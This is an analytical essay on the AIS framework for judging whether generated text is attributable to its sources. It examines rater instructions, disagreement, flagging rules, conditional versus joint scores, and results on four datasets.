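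Rashkin and colleagues write that AIS "does not set policy" on where to draw the line. That remark is about how far a system's output may depart from its source, from near-verbatim extracts to a synthesis of information, but it suggests how they would answer the objection. Leaving the level of confidence open is useful because someone who builds a medical reference tool may reasonably want a higher level than someone who builds a trivia game. But it also makes scores harder to compare. Two groups that choose different levels can get different scores for the same outputs, and raters who only answer yes or no never record which level they applied.

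#### Background knowledge

Some claims follow from a source only if the hearer also knows a fact the source doesn't contain. People know different facts, so the same source can support a claim for one hearer but not for another.

Korman and colleagues give two examples. A text about the colour of ferrous sulfate heptahydrate supports the same claim about FeSO₄·7H₂O for a chemist, who knows that both names refer to the same compound. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" supports "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for most New Zealanders, but not for someone who has never heard of Tauranga.

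Korman and colleagues solve this by defining entailment relative to a group of readers, such as the intended users of a search tool. AIS could do the same by replacing the generic hearer with a typical member of a named group. A study would then have to name the group its score applied to, and ideally recruit raters from it. They note that annotators without training in chemistry would miss the entailment about ferrous sulfate, even if the tool was for chemists.

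The AIS instructions instead have raters set aside sources that require expert knowledge to understand, such as a table of the enzymes in the Krebs cycle (a series of chemical reactions in cells). This keeps raters from guessing, but the scores then apply only to material a layperson can follow.

Even when raters know the same facts, it can be unclear which facts they may use. In one example from the instructions, a system states that the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the source gives only the year. The correct judgment is that the source does not support the statement. A rater who knows that the subway opened in October has to ignore that fact, just as a rater who knows the date of *Carousel* has to ignore it when checking the answer about "You'll Never Walk Alone".

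One could try to allow outside knowledge that connects facts in the source but not knowledge that adds a new fact. Raters could then use the fact that the three films make up the trilogy, but not the month in which the subway opened. But it's hard to say whether "Tauranga is in New Zealand" connects or adds. Rashkin and colleagues reported a simpler rule in the preprint, where they said they told raters to apply the test "strictly", without assumptions beyond what the text conveys. Taken literally, that would rule out the trilogy claim. The journal version omits the sentence reporting this instruction, but still requires that raters be able to infer every part of a reply directly from the source.

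#### Strict and lenient hearers

A strict hearer affirms a claim only if the source leaves no reasonable doubt, while a lenient one fills small gaps with the most natural assumption and so affirms some claims that the strict one would not. Because the definition makes attribution depend on what the hearer affirms, "attributable" means something different for each hearer.

Raters disagreed in one case about whether a surname was enough to identify someone. A user asked what awards Ann Veneman had won, and a system replied that she received one from the University of California, Davis, in 2009. The source listed the award but referred to its recipient only as "she" and "veneman". Three of five raters marked the reply as not attributable because they couldn't be sure that this was Ann Veneman, while the other two presumably thought it was obvious.

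In another conversation, the reply was about a charity that the musician John Mayer founded. The source described the founder as "mayer". The raters accepted this, but two of the researchers, who rated the same example as experts, did not. The passage did include his full name, in a sentence about the "john mayer items" that the charity auctioned.

Rashkin and colleagues responded to such cases by setting some standards in the instructions, including whether identifying someone requires a first and last name, and whether a place name is enough when no other well-known place shares it. These rules make raters more consistent by moving them towards one kind of hearer. They are also policy decisions about what counts as support, even if the definition leaves those decisions open.

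A single level of confidence can't easily describe how strict raters were, either. Raters marked one summary about Gary Johnson, manager of the football club Cheltenham Town, as fully supported. In the summary, Johnson asked his players to write a promise on a sheet of paper, but in the article he wrote it himself and asked them to sign it. Under the instructions, changing even a slight detail makes a summary not fully attributable, so a strict hearer should have rejected this one. Raters could thus be strict about a missing first name and lenient about who wrote a document.

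### Whether disagreement is noise

Sampling raters works best if there is one right answer and raters deviate from it by accident. If they hold different but stable views, a majority vote shows only which view is more common in the panel. Rashkin and colleagues call the use of personal knowledge in such judgements "inherently noisy" and cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in support, although those two argue that much of the disagreement they found isn't noise.

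They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five natural language inference datasets and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

If disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around a single value. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single cluster and another that could have several, then tested both on ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had only one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. When the two models differed, the one that allowed several clusters generally predicted the held-back ratings better. In one example, raters disagreed on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Such splits would probably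 persist if more people rated the pair.

Suppose that 60% of a large pool of raters would accept a claim and 40% would reject it, each for a stable reason. Most members of a random panel of five would then reject the claim about 32% of the time. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that future users of AIS separate unanimous verdicts from those that may involve real ambiguity, which would identify many of these cases. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski go further and recommend keeping the full distribution of answers instead of one label.

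Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They showed raters the same contrast as two single words, as two sentences, or as a paragraph and a sentence. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Evidence of separate clusters in the ratings also increased from words to sentences, but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs. They regard this as exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to read. Still, it suggests that a longer source passage may not make AIS raters agree more.

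The 20% figure doesn't carry over directly to AIS. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light, whereas AIS raters had training and detailed guidance. The slider also distinguished claims the first sentence contradicts from claims it leaves open. In one example about boating and picnicking, one group of raters chose contradiction and a smaller group chose a neutral answer. An AIS rater would answer no in either case, so this disagreement would disappear.

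A later paper, *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), describes another source of disagreement, in sentences where the reader has to supply an activity, such as "she began the book". Raters disagreed because some found it hard to imagine a different scenario. Typically only one of the labels was correct, so keeping every answer in such cases would also keep mistakes.

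Both kinds of disagreement could arise over the 558 minutes. A rater who has never considered that there might be longer editions may accept the total, then change their mind when someone points out the possibility. Another may know about the longer editions and still think the natural reading is good enough. Better instructions or a discussion could correct the oversight, but only a decision about how strict to be would resolve the difference in standards.

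### Where the test does not apply

The "according to" test works only for statements, so questions fail condition 3. Commands have no explicature under the formal definition, since every explicature is a declarative sentence or a question. Leaving out commands excludes much useful output, such as recipes and safety instructions. If a system answers a question about a medicine with "Take the tablets with food", its leaflet may fully support the advice, but the sentence is outside the scope of AIS. The statement "The leaflet advises taking the tablets with food" would be in scope.

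The test also applies to opinions. In one example from the instructions, a reply describes Louis XIV as "a very good person", and raters should mark this as unsupported because the source doesn't contain that judgement. If a source did contain it, a hearer could affirm that, according to that source, Louis XIV was a very good person.

Replies about the source itself fit the test less well. A reader can easily verify "This paragraph doesn't give his age" by reading the paragraph, but it would be odd to say "According to this paragraph, this paragraph doesn't give his age," because the paragraph contains no such statement. The definition has no special provision for such replies, although they may be the most honest answer when a source is inadequate.

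Friendly personal remarks in conversation lower a system's score. In one dataset, a user who grew up in Kentucky asked whether the other speaker had ever been there. The reply, written by a person, said that the speaker's parents were from Kentucky and that the speaker had visited a few times. The source only described where Kentucky is. Unlike a standalone question, which falls outside the definition, a remark about one's parents is a statement with a clear meaning, so it meets condition 3. It fails condition 4 because no encyclopedia article would support it.

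Rashkin and colleagues consider it unclear how to score only the informative part of the output when a system both informs and entertains. They also leave open whether a system should exist at all if people can't easily tell which of its statements need a source.

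## The two questions put to raters

Raters go through two screens, each with one yes-or-no question. They work from written instructions that explain both questions with examples, not from the formal definition. Rashkin and colleagues wrote separate instructions for conversations, news summaries and tables.

In one conversational example, a user asks when the subway opened in New York, and the system replies that it opened in 1904. On the first screen, the rater sees the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation and the reply, but no source. The rater then answers the question, "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" This reply is clear, so the rater chooses yes.

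The second screen adds the source, an encyclopedia paragraph about the subway. The rater decides whether this paragraph fully supports all the information in the reply. It gives 1904 as the opening year, so the answer is yes again and the reply passes. If the rater had answered no on the first screen, they would have gone straight to the next item.

Raters should answer no to either question when in doubt. They should mark an output as unclear if they aren't sure what it means, and as supported only if every part of it clearly follows from the source.

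Later studies kept this order. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, asked raters both questions about short factual answers and counted an answer as attributable only if it got a yes to both. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of ratings for 96,645 summaries in six languages, uses a longer list of questions. Raters first see the summary alone and say whether it is comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical. If it isn't comprehensible, the rating ends there. Otherwise they see the article and answer three more questions, one of which is about attribution as AIS defines it. Raters can also answer "unsure", an option AIS doesn't offer.

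### How the screens match the definition

The two questions cover most of the formal definition, but not all of it.

| Condition in the definition | What the rater does |
|---|---|
| The system supplies a source P | Nothing, unless the source is missing, in which case the rater flags the item |
| The sentence is interpretable in its context | Answers the first question |
| Its explicature is a standalone proposition | Nothing |
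| The explicature is attributable to P | Answers the second question |

The instructions for conversations split the second question into two steps. In step A, the rater works out what information the reply provides, which amounts to finding its explicature. In step B, the rater uses the "according to" test to decide whether that information accurately represents the source. The instructions use the paraphrased replies about *Days of Our Lives* to teach step A.

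Neither question has raters check whether the output is a statement. A rater who saw "Have you heard that album?" would presumably find it clear and then have to decide, without instructions for such a case, whether a source supports it.

The first question also asks whether the output is interpretable "to you", while the instructions for summaries and tables ask whether it is interpretable "on its own". The answers can differ. The instructions class the caption "Bradman scored 299" as unclear because it doesn't specify what he scored in. A cricket fan might recognise Don Bradman's 299 not out against South Africa in 1932 and find the caption clear.

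The instructions don't mention the time of reading, although it is part of the formal context. One of their examples of a clear summary mentions an earthquake that hit Kathmandu "today". The earthquake was in April 2015, so the summary would be false if "today" meant the day a rater read it. Raters evidently have to read it as if it were the day the news article was published, though they haven't seen the article yet.

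### Why the source is hidden at first

When a speaker is slightly unclear, the listener usually looks for the most sensible meaning and carries on. Rashkin and colleagues cite Grice on this cooperation and expect raters to do the same for a machine, partly because people tend to treat a conversational system as if it were a person. Raters may therefore be "forgiving" of unclear output, especially if they can find the missing context in the source.

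The instructions include a second version of the earthquake summary that doesn't mention the earthquake or the city. It begins "seismologists put the magnitude at 7.9", and raters should mark it as unclear because someone who has only the summary wouldn't know which earthquake it describes. A rater with the article open would quickly learn that there had been an earthquake in Kathmandu and might not notice that the summary leaves this out.

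A visible source would also make the second question partly circular. The rater would use the source to fill in what the summary claims, then check that claim against the same source. Vague outputs would tend to pass because the source would supply their missing details.

Hiding the source prevents this only on the first screen. On the second, raters can see the source while they work out what the reply claims, and the instructions tell them to ignore it completely during that step. By then they have at least read the reply once without the source.

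One example in the instructions suggests how easily this kind of repair happens. A user asks who expanded the Palace of Versailles to its present size, and the system replies, "louis xiv, his successor, was a very good person." Nobody in the conversation has mentioned a predecessor, so it is unclear who "his" refers to. But the source begins with "Louis XIII's successor, Louis XIV", which resolves the pronoun.

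Elsewhere, the instructions tell raters to mark a reply as unclear for the same fault. Asked who sings in the film *Walk Hard*, a system answers that "he" and John C. Reilly sang all the songs, without saying who "he" is. Yet the instructions use the Versailles reply as an example for the second question, which raters reach only if they find the reply clear. Whoever chose the example could probably see the source, which would have made the fault easy to miss.

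Rashkin and colleagues say they found in their experiments that hiding the source is "crucial" for keeping raters strict. But they give no figures and report no experiment in which raters answered the first question with the source visible. They did test removing the first question, but that doesn't show the effect of hiding the source. The claim therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and the researchers' own experience.

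Raters can also use what they already know to fill gaps in a reply. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, used the same two steps for answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Some raters judged each answer in the user's language, and others judged an English version. Asked how many countries there are in the United States, the system answered "50". The passage described the United States as a country composed of 50 states.

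English-speaking raters accepted the answer "50", but Telugu-speaking raters rejected the Telugu version. Muller and colleagues suspect that people familiar with the United States read the question loosely, as if it were about states. Under the AIS definition, the Telugu speakers were right. Given the question, "50" means that the United States contains 50 countries, which the passage doesn't support. Hiding the passage wouldn't have helped, because raters who read the question as being about states didn't need the passage to know that there are 50.

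### One unsupported detail is enough

On the second screen, raters choose between "fully attributable" and "not fully attributable". They choose "not fully attributable" both for an output that is mostly supported and for one with no support.

The reply that the subway opened in "late 1904" fails because of a single word.

Another user asks who has won the most Most Valuable Player awards at the All-Star Game, an annual basketball match. The reply lists six players as four-time winners. According to the source, only Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant have won four, while the other four have won three each. The reply includes the two names that answer the question, but it fails because it is wrong about the others.

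The reply about Versailles fails because it gives an opinion of Louis XIV. The instructions call the answer otherwise correct because the source describes how he expanded the palace. That is generous, since the reply never says that he expanded it. As a full sentence, the reply claims only that he was someone's successor and a very good person.

Rashkin and colleagues justify the rule by reasoning that an output with even one unsupported part is not supported as a whole. This makes sense for a user who can't tell which part to doubt. Someone who reads the list of six basketball players can't know that two of the entries are right. But the verdict gives little information about how bad the output is. The subway reply, with one unsupported word, gets the same mark as the basketball reply, with four false claims.

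The rule also favors cautious answers. A system that answers "late 1904" may be more helpful than one that answers "1904", but it fails unless its source gives the month. A developer who chose between systems on this score alone would therefore tend to favor the one that offered less detail.

A strict rule requires raters to check every detail, which can be difficult even for the people who write the instructions. In one example, a summary describes a rugby match that Saracens lost to Clermont. According to the instructions, raters should reject the summary because it names the stadium, which the article doesn't, and because it calls the opposing team "the sarries". But Sarries is a nickname for Saracens, and the article supports the summary's claim that their pack contained five English-qualified forwards. The summary still fails because of the stadium, but without that detail, the misreading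 would have led raters to reject a summary that was probably supported.

The examples give raters little help in judging how freely a summary may reword its source. The only summary that the instructions present as fully supported is about a convicted murderer who tried to carve "666" into his forehead, and most of it repeats the article nearly word for word.

### What raters have to ignore

The instructions tell raters not to consider whether the source is correct or trustworthy, and add that a separate task will cover this. The study includes no such task because Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as outside its scope.

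Raters of conversations also have to ignore relevance, as they did with the list of British Invasion bands.

Raters need the earlier conversation to understand a reply, but they can't use it as evidence. In one exchange, the system tells the user that the turmoil in the band the Verve continued into their 1995 album *A Northern Soul*. The user later asks which other album the band released, and the system repeats the remark. The source passage for the later reply is about the band's next album, *Urban Hymns*.

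All five raters marked the reply as not attributable because the passage contains nothing about turmoil in 1995, and the system's own earlier statement doesn't count as a source. The reply also doesn't answer the question, but it didn't fail for that reason. Rashkin and colleagues report that replies grounded in an earlier turn instead of the source were common in this dataset. These replies can look informative, so a rater who checked them against the whole screen might mark them as attributable.

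### When raters flag an item

Both screens have a button for flagging items that raters can't reasonably judge. In the instructions for conversations, there are four grounds for doing so:

1. Part of the item is missing, such as the user's question, the reply or the source.
2. The text contains unintelligible artefacts, such as web code or an unformatted table.
3. The source is underspecified, meaning that it is too short or lacks information that raters need for a judgement.
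4. The source requires expert knowledge.

A "no" to either question counts against the system, whereas flagging an item excludes it from the score.

It isn't obvious whether raters should answer no to the first question or flag the item when text is badly garbled. The instructions list "malformed phrases and sentences" as a reason to answer no and "malformed text" as a reason to flag. The examples suggest that the first is for bad grammar and the second for technical glitches. A reply about the start of the Great Depression that seems to be missing its subject is uninterpretable, while a caption that gives the lowest temperature in Porto Alegre as "?? 0.3°C" should get a flag.

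Excluding an item makes sense if the debris is in the source, since the system didn't write the source. It is less clear why a system should benefit from the exclusion when the debris is in its own output. In the study of table descriptions, raters flagged 3% to 6% of the outputs from the three T5 models, citing problems such as character encoding errors. They flagged none from ByT5, a related family of models.

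Excluding flagged outputs can raise a score by several points. Raters flagged 6% of the outputs from the largest T5 model and found 89.4% of the rest interpretable. If the flagged outputs had counted as uninterpretable, the score would have been about 84%. The largest ByT5 model scored 79.5%, so T5's lead would have shrunk from about ten points to less than five.

The fourth ground, expert knowledge, has a similar problem. In one example, a caption gives fluorine's longest-lived isotope as 18mF, with a half-life of 162 nanoseconds. The source is a table of isotopes with columns for nuclear spin and decay modes, and raters are supposed to flag the item because evaluating it requires a deeper understanding of the science. But a careful layperson could see that the caption is wrong by comparing the half-lives in one column, which lists fluorine-19 as stable and fluorine-18 at nearly 110 minutes.

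The other example, about the Krebs cycle, is also false because the system calls "kreb" an enzyme, apparently because the user's question mentioned the cycle. In both cases, flagging the item keeps it from counting as a failure. But raters are instructed to judge an item if they can understand enough of the source, and they didn't always flag specialised tables. One table used only abbreviations for its column headings, yet raters still rejected a caption that credited the baseball player Manny Trillo with 1,562 stolen bases.

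#### How many flags remove an item

A rater who flags an item doesn't judge it, but the other raters still may. Rashkin and colleagues calculate results from the ratings that remain. They don't state how many of the five raters must flag an item before it is excluded from the score. One flag leaves four ratings, which can split two to two, with no majority.

Muller and colleagues use three raters. They drop an item if two or more raters flag it, and label an answer as attributable if at least two raters say it is. A single flag makes it harder for an answer to pass, because both of the remaining raters then have to say yes, rather than any two of the three.

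Flags were fairly uncommon in the AIS studies. Raters flagged the most outputs in Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of chats in which one person can consult Wikipedia, at 4% to 8.5% depending on the system. They flagged only a few in QReCC, a dataset of question-answering conversations. The source in Wizard of Wikipedia was a single sentence, which may explain some of the difference, but Rashkin and colleagues don't break the flags down by reason.

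Exclusions can distort results far more in other studies. The evaluation of GopherCite, a system that answers questions with evidence from Google Search, started with 307 questions but discarded 192 because raters had skipped some items, with little explanation of why. Bohnet and colleagues find the resulting accuracy of 80% hard to interpret. If that figure applies to the 115 remaining questions, the share of good answers over all 307 could be anywhere between 30% and 93%, depending on how many of the discarded questions had good answers.

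### Sources that don't name their subject

The third ground for a flag, an underspecified source, is the hardest to separate from an ordinary failure. A user asks where the Hero Golf Challenge is being played, and the system replies that the event will be at the Albany development in the Bahamas. The source gives the same location but refers only to "the event". Under the instructions, raters should flag the item because they cannot know whether this event is the Hero Golf Challenge.

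The source for the reply about Ann Veneman's award had a similar gap, since it gave only a surname. The reply failed by three votes to two.

In both cases, the source may well be about the right subject but doesn't establish this. One could argue that a surname gives raters something to judge and "the event" does not, which would explain why the golf item is flagged and the Veneman item gets a verdict. Oddly, though, the golf source identifies its subject less well than the Veneman source, yet the golf reply is left out of the score while the Veneman reply counts as unsupported.

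The formal definition has only two outcomes, attributable and not attributable, with no third for sources that are too vague. The source sentence here doesn't mention the Hero Golf Challenge, so nobody could properly affirm "According to this sentence, the Hero Golf Challenge will be played in the Bahamas." The reply fails the "according to" test and isn't attributable.

The flag is defensible in these studies. For the two conversation datasets, the researchers gave each system a preselected passage, so the system isn't at fault if the passage never names its subject. But a system that finds its own sources is responsible for its choice. If it cites a sentence about an unnamed event, its user can't verify the answer, and AIS should detect that failure.

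How raters treat sources that don't name their subject could noticeably affect a system's score. Suppose that out of 100 clear replies, 80 are supported, 10 are unsupported and 10 have such sources. If raters flag the last 10, leaving 90, the system scores 80 out of 90, or 89%. If they mark them as not attributable, it scores 80%. If raters flag vague passages, a system could improve its score by citing them when its evidence is weak.

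The instructions also call a source underspecified if it lacks the information to determine whether it supports the reply. Taken literally, this would cover the subway paragraph, which doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the subway opened late in 1904. Yet raters should answer no for that reply and not flag it. The examples better fit a narrower rule, in which raters flag an item if they can't tell what the source is about and answer no if the source merely lacks a detail.

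Some cases are still hard to judge under this narrower rule. One user asks about the super-fast boy in *The Incredibles*, and the system names Spencer Fox as the actor who plays Dashiell Robert Parr. The source gives both names and describes the character as a child with super-speed, but it doesn't name the film. Raters should flag this answer too, even though the source's description closely matches the question.

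Raters were more lenient when a passage contained the full name somewhere. Besides the reply about John Mayer's charity, they also accepted one about John Adams's legal studies. The Adams passage gave his full name only in a portrait caption. The Veneman passage had no first name, which may be why that example failed.

### How the task changes for summaries and tables

All three versions of the task ask the same two questions, but they differ in what raters see.

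| | Conversation | News summary | Table description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | The conversation so far and the reply | The summary alone | The caption alone |
| Source on the second screen | A passage or a single sentence | The whole article | The table, its title, section title and accompanying text, with some cells highlighted |
| Example of an unclear output | "it was in 2009, but it was white" | A summary about "the bill" that doesn't identify the bill | "There are 87,814 Albanians, 624 Serbs and 361 Roma" |
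| Extra point to ignore | Whether the reply is relevant | None | Whether the caption covers the highlighted cells |
| Grounds for a flag | All four | All except an underspecified source | All except an underspecified source |

Summaries and captions have no conversation before them, so they have to identify everything they mention. "The show is on NBC" is clear as a reply to a question about a named show, but would be unclear as a caption. An underspecified source is also less of a problem for these tasks, because the extra information on the second screen, such as a whole article or a table with a title, usually makes clear what the text is about.

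Tables can still be vague in other ways. In one example, a caption states how many "seats" a candidate won in each district in the 1825 election for Costa Rica's head of state. The table lists the numbers but doesn't identify them as seats, so raters should mark the caption as not fully attributable. The source in the golf example also didn't identify its subject, but the instructions call for a flag in that case.

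The instructions use one table to illustrate different outcomes. As Rashkin and colleagues reproduce it, the table ranks 2011 hip-hop albums by first-week sales. *Watch the Throne* by Jay-Z and Kanye West sold 436,000 copies and *Lasers* by Lupe Fiasco sold 204,000. A caption that gives these figures for the right albums is fully attributable. Another caption swaps the figures and credits Fiasco as an artist on *Watch the Throne*, so it is clear but not attributable.

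The third caption has the right figures but calls both records "the number one album of the year". Raters should stop at the first screen, because only one album can be number one for a year and the caption doesn't specify which year. The table's chart-position column shows that both albums entered the chart at number one, so a rater who could see the table could guess that this was the intended meaning and let the caption pass.

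Captions for tables often require some inference, which the instructions allow. In another example, the caption says that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in the municipality of Gjilan in Kosovo, "followed by Serbs with 624 and Roma with 361". The table doesn't rank the groups, but raters should accept the caption because anyone can see from the numbers which group is largest.

A rater who checked every detail against the whole source would have good reason to reject this caption, although the instructions present it as fully supported. The text above the table also puts Serbs second, but it mentions 978 Turks, whom the table includes under "others". By those numbers, Turks are the second-largest group and the caption is wrong.

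## How the score is computed and what the first studies found

Five raters judge each output, and a majority vote decides whether it is interpretable and whether the source fully supports it. Rashkin and colleagues report two percentages for each system. "Int" is the share of outputs judged interpretable, and "AIS" is the share of those interpretable outputs judged fully supported. Outputs excluded because of flags count towards neither figure.

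A majority vote doesn't show how close the verdicts were. If exactly three of the five raters accepted each of a system's outputs, the system would score 100%, even though 40% of the votes went against it. Fewer raters can also end up answering the second question, because those who find an output unclear never see the source. When an output passes the first question by three votes to two, only three people judge whether the source supports it, so two votes make a majority. Rashkin and colleagues don't describe a special rule for such cases.

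### Conditional and joint scores

The AIS column gives a conditional score, which is the share of interpretable outputs that raters found fully supported. The joint score is the share of all rated outputs that are both interpretable and fully supported, and it equals Int multiplied by the conditional score. If raters find 40 of a system's 100 replies interpretable and 36 of those fully supported, its conditional score is 90% and its joint score is 36%.

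With one exception, Rashkin and colleagues publish Int and AIS but not their product, so the joint scores below come from multiplying the two.

The two scores can differ widely, as they did in the study of QReCC, a dataset of question-answering conversations. One system, a small version of T5 that was prompted but not trained on the dataset, answered "ginger" when a user asked how the Wildhearts had met. Its conditional score was 82.6%, but raters found only 43% of its answers interpretable, so its joint score was about 36%. After training on QReCC, the same model had a conditional score of 87.9% and a joint score of 87%. The joint scores of the two versions are 51 points apart, while their conditional scores differ by only five points, which is not statistically significant.

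In the study of table descriptions, the choice of score changes which system is ahead. ByT5-Base has a higher conditional score than T5-Base, at 88.5% against 86.6%. But raters found 78.9% of its captions interpretable, compared with 91.1% for T5-Base, so its joint score is lower, at about 70% against about 79%. T5-Base would still be ahead, at about 75%, if the 5% of its captions that raters flagged counted as failures.

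ByT5-Base's lead on the conditional score means little because, with about 160 interpretable captions, sampling error alone is about five points in either direction. Its captions were harder to understand, which is a clearer difference between the two systems, but the conditional score leaves that out.

Conditional scores are also based on different sets of outputs for different systems. If one system writes gibberish whenever a question is difficult, raters judge its support only on the easy questions, while they judge a system that always writes clearly on all of them. The joint score avoids this problem, but it is 70% both for a system that is always clear and supported 70% of the time and for one that is clear 70% of the time and always supported when clear. A developer who wants to fix a system therefore needs both the percentage of outputs that are clear and the percentage of clear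 outputs that are supported.

For comparing systems, the joint score is closer to the formal definition than the figure in the column headed "AIS". A statement must be interpretable to have the AIS property, so the joint score is the share of outputs that have it. Bohnet and colleagues later used the joint score.

### The four studies

Rashkin and colleagues rated 200 outputs from each system in each of four datasets, along with samples of the datasets' human-written reference texts. They chose systems that would produce a range of outputs, not just the best systems available. For three of the datasets they predicted which systems would do best, so the results test the rating procedure. The systems date from 2017 to the early 2020s and are long obsolete.

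| Dataset | System | Interpretable (%) | Conditional AIS (%) | Joint AIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | T5-Small, prompted | 43.0 | 82.6 | 35.5 |
| QReCC | T5-Base, prompted | 47.0 | 69.1 | 32.5 |
| QReCC | T5-Small, trained, no document | 57.8 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| QReCC | T5-Base, trained, no document | 59.8 | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| QReCC | T5-Small, trained, with document | 99.0 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| QReCC | T5-Base, trained, with document | 98.0 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
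| QReCC | Human reference | 99.0 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Original 2019 system | 84.4 | 19.8 | 16.7 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 98.4 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | dodecaDialogue | 100.0 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with controls | 99.5 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human reference | 100.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| CNN/DailyMail | MatchSum (copies sentences) | 90.0 | 99.4 | 89.5 |
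| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator (copies and rewrites) | 90.0 | 97.8 | 88.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BigBird (rewrites) | 90.0 | 87.2 | 78.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Human reference | 86.0 | 54.1 | 46.5 |
| ToTTo | ByT5-Base | 78.9 | 88.5 | 69.8 |
| ToTTo | ByT5-XL | 79.5 | 86.2 | 68.5 |
| ToTTo | T5-Small | 86.5 | 88.6 | 76.6 |
| ToTTo | T5-Base | 91.1 | 86.6 | 78.9 |
| ToTTo | T5-XL | 89.4 | 85.1 | 76.1 |
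| ToTTo | Human reference | 83.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |

#### QReCC

For QReCC, Rashkin and colleagues used conversations of up to five turns and supplied a passage chosen because it contained the answer. They predicted that versions of T5 that saw only the conversation would score much lower than those that could read the passage.

The conditional score fell from about 88% to between 22% and 25%. It would have fallen much less if raters had simply approved anything that sounded plausible. It didn't fall to zero, presumably because a model can reproduce a fact from its earlier training that the passage happens to confirm. The only joint score the paper reports is the 15% of answers that passed both questions.

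The answers were also less clear without the document. Raters found fewer than 60% of them interpretable, and the conditional score doesn't reflect this drop in clarity.

#### Wizard of Wikipedia

Rashkin and colleagues used only the Wizard of Wikipedia turns that followed a question, to avoid replies that were pure small talk. They expected the best result from a version of T5 that some of them had designed to stay close to its source.

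Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) describe that system in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. They labelled every human reply in the training data by whether it used the first person, how many of its words came from the source sentence, and whether a classifier judged that it followed from the source. The model learned to associate each label with a style of reply. For new replies, the researchers always set the labels to no first person, high word overlap and support from the source. They also had the model try up to ten times to produce a reply that met all three criteria.

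The controlled system's conditional score was 92.4%, compared with 39.8% for T5 without the labels. All four systems also ranked in the same order in an earlier human evaluation by Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues. Three raters scored each reply's faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.48 for the original system, 3.66 for plain T5, 4.37 for dodecaDialogue and 4.42 for T5 with both labels and repeated attempts.

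The top two systems score almost the same on the five-point scale but are 32 points apart under AIS. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that one unsupported detail makes a whole reply fail under AIS. A reply that adds a small personal remark to a well-supported fact could get a 4 on the scale but would fail under AIS.

#### News summaries and tables

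For news, the researchers compared three summarization models. MatchSum copies sentences from the article, BigBird writes new ones, and the pointer-generator network can do both. The researchers predicted that more copying would lead to higher scores, and it did. Of the 180 MatchSum summaries that raters found interpretable, only one was not fully supported by its article. BigBird scored significantly lower than MatchSum, but the pointer-generator did not.

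The researchers made no such prediction for ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. The five systems' conditional scores were within four points of each other. Larger models tended to do slightly worse than smaller ones, as they had in QReCC, but most of these differences were too small to be significant.

#### How demanding these tests were

All three predictions were correct, but a much cruder measure, word overlap with the source, would have confirmed some of them too. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues also measured the share of words in each system's replies that appeared in the source sentence. It was 48% for the original system, 64% for T5, 81% for dodecaDialogue and 85% for the controlled T5, the same order as under AIS. The prediction for news summaries was simply that AIS scores would rise with the amount of copying.

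The rankings show that AIS gives sensible results when systems differ greatly, but not that it does better than counting shared words. Word overlap doesn't always indicate support because, as Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues point out, dropping "not" from a sentence barely changes the overlap but reverses the meaning. Some individual verdicts do show raters considering more than shared words. For instance, a majority rejected the reply about Ann Veneman's award, although it repeated its source almost exactly.

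### Why the human-written texts scored low

In two of the datasets, the human-written references scored lower than every system. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 15.6% of the human replies were fully supported, and in CNN/DailyMail, 54.1% of the interpretable human summaries were. Systems learn to imitate these references, and researchers often treat similarity to them as a sign of quality.

However, the human references scored 87.8% in QReCC and 91% in ToTTo, where they had the highest conditional score. The low scores on other datasets have more to do with how researchers collected the data than with human writing in general. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that nobody had told the writers to be as faithful as possible to the source.

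Crowd workers wrote the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, and they were supposed to be engaging as well as informative. They could use as much or as little of the Wikipedia text as they liked, and many talked about themselves, like the person whose parents were from Kentucky. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues found that 44% of the replies in the training data used the first person. Using a classifier, they estimated that the source supported only 23% of the replies.

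Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result by hand in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. Two linguists classified 200 human replies from the training data and found that 62% contained something the source didn't support. Another 24.1% were fully supported and suited the conversation, and 8.5% were supported but uncooperative, meaning they didn't fit what the other person had said. Crowd workers classified 4,000 replies and found unsupported content in 74.4%. About half of the unsupported replies expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Different people using different methods found that most replies lacked full support, so unusually strict AIS raters can't be the main reason for the low score.

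Another problem is that the CNN/DailyMail references weren't written as standalone summaries. Each one consists of bullet points that accompanied an article on one of the two news sites, joined together. Rashkin and colleagues noticed that the references sometimes mention a picture or headline that the dataset doesn't include, or assume that readers have been following the story.

*SummEval* (2020), a collection of ratings for summaries from the same dataset, reports similar faults. Some reference summaries contained hyperlinks or teasers for other articles, which raters treated as hallucinations. Three experts rated the references 4.47 out of 5 on average for consistency with the article, while four systems that only copy sentences from it scored between 4.97 and 4.99.

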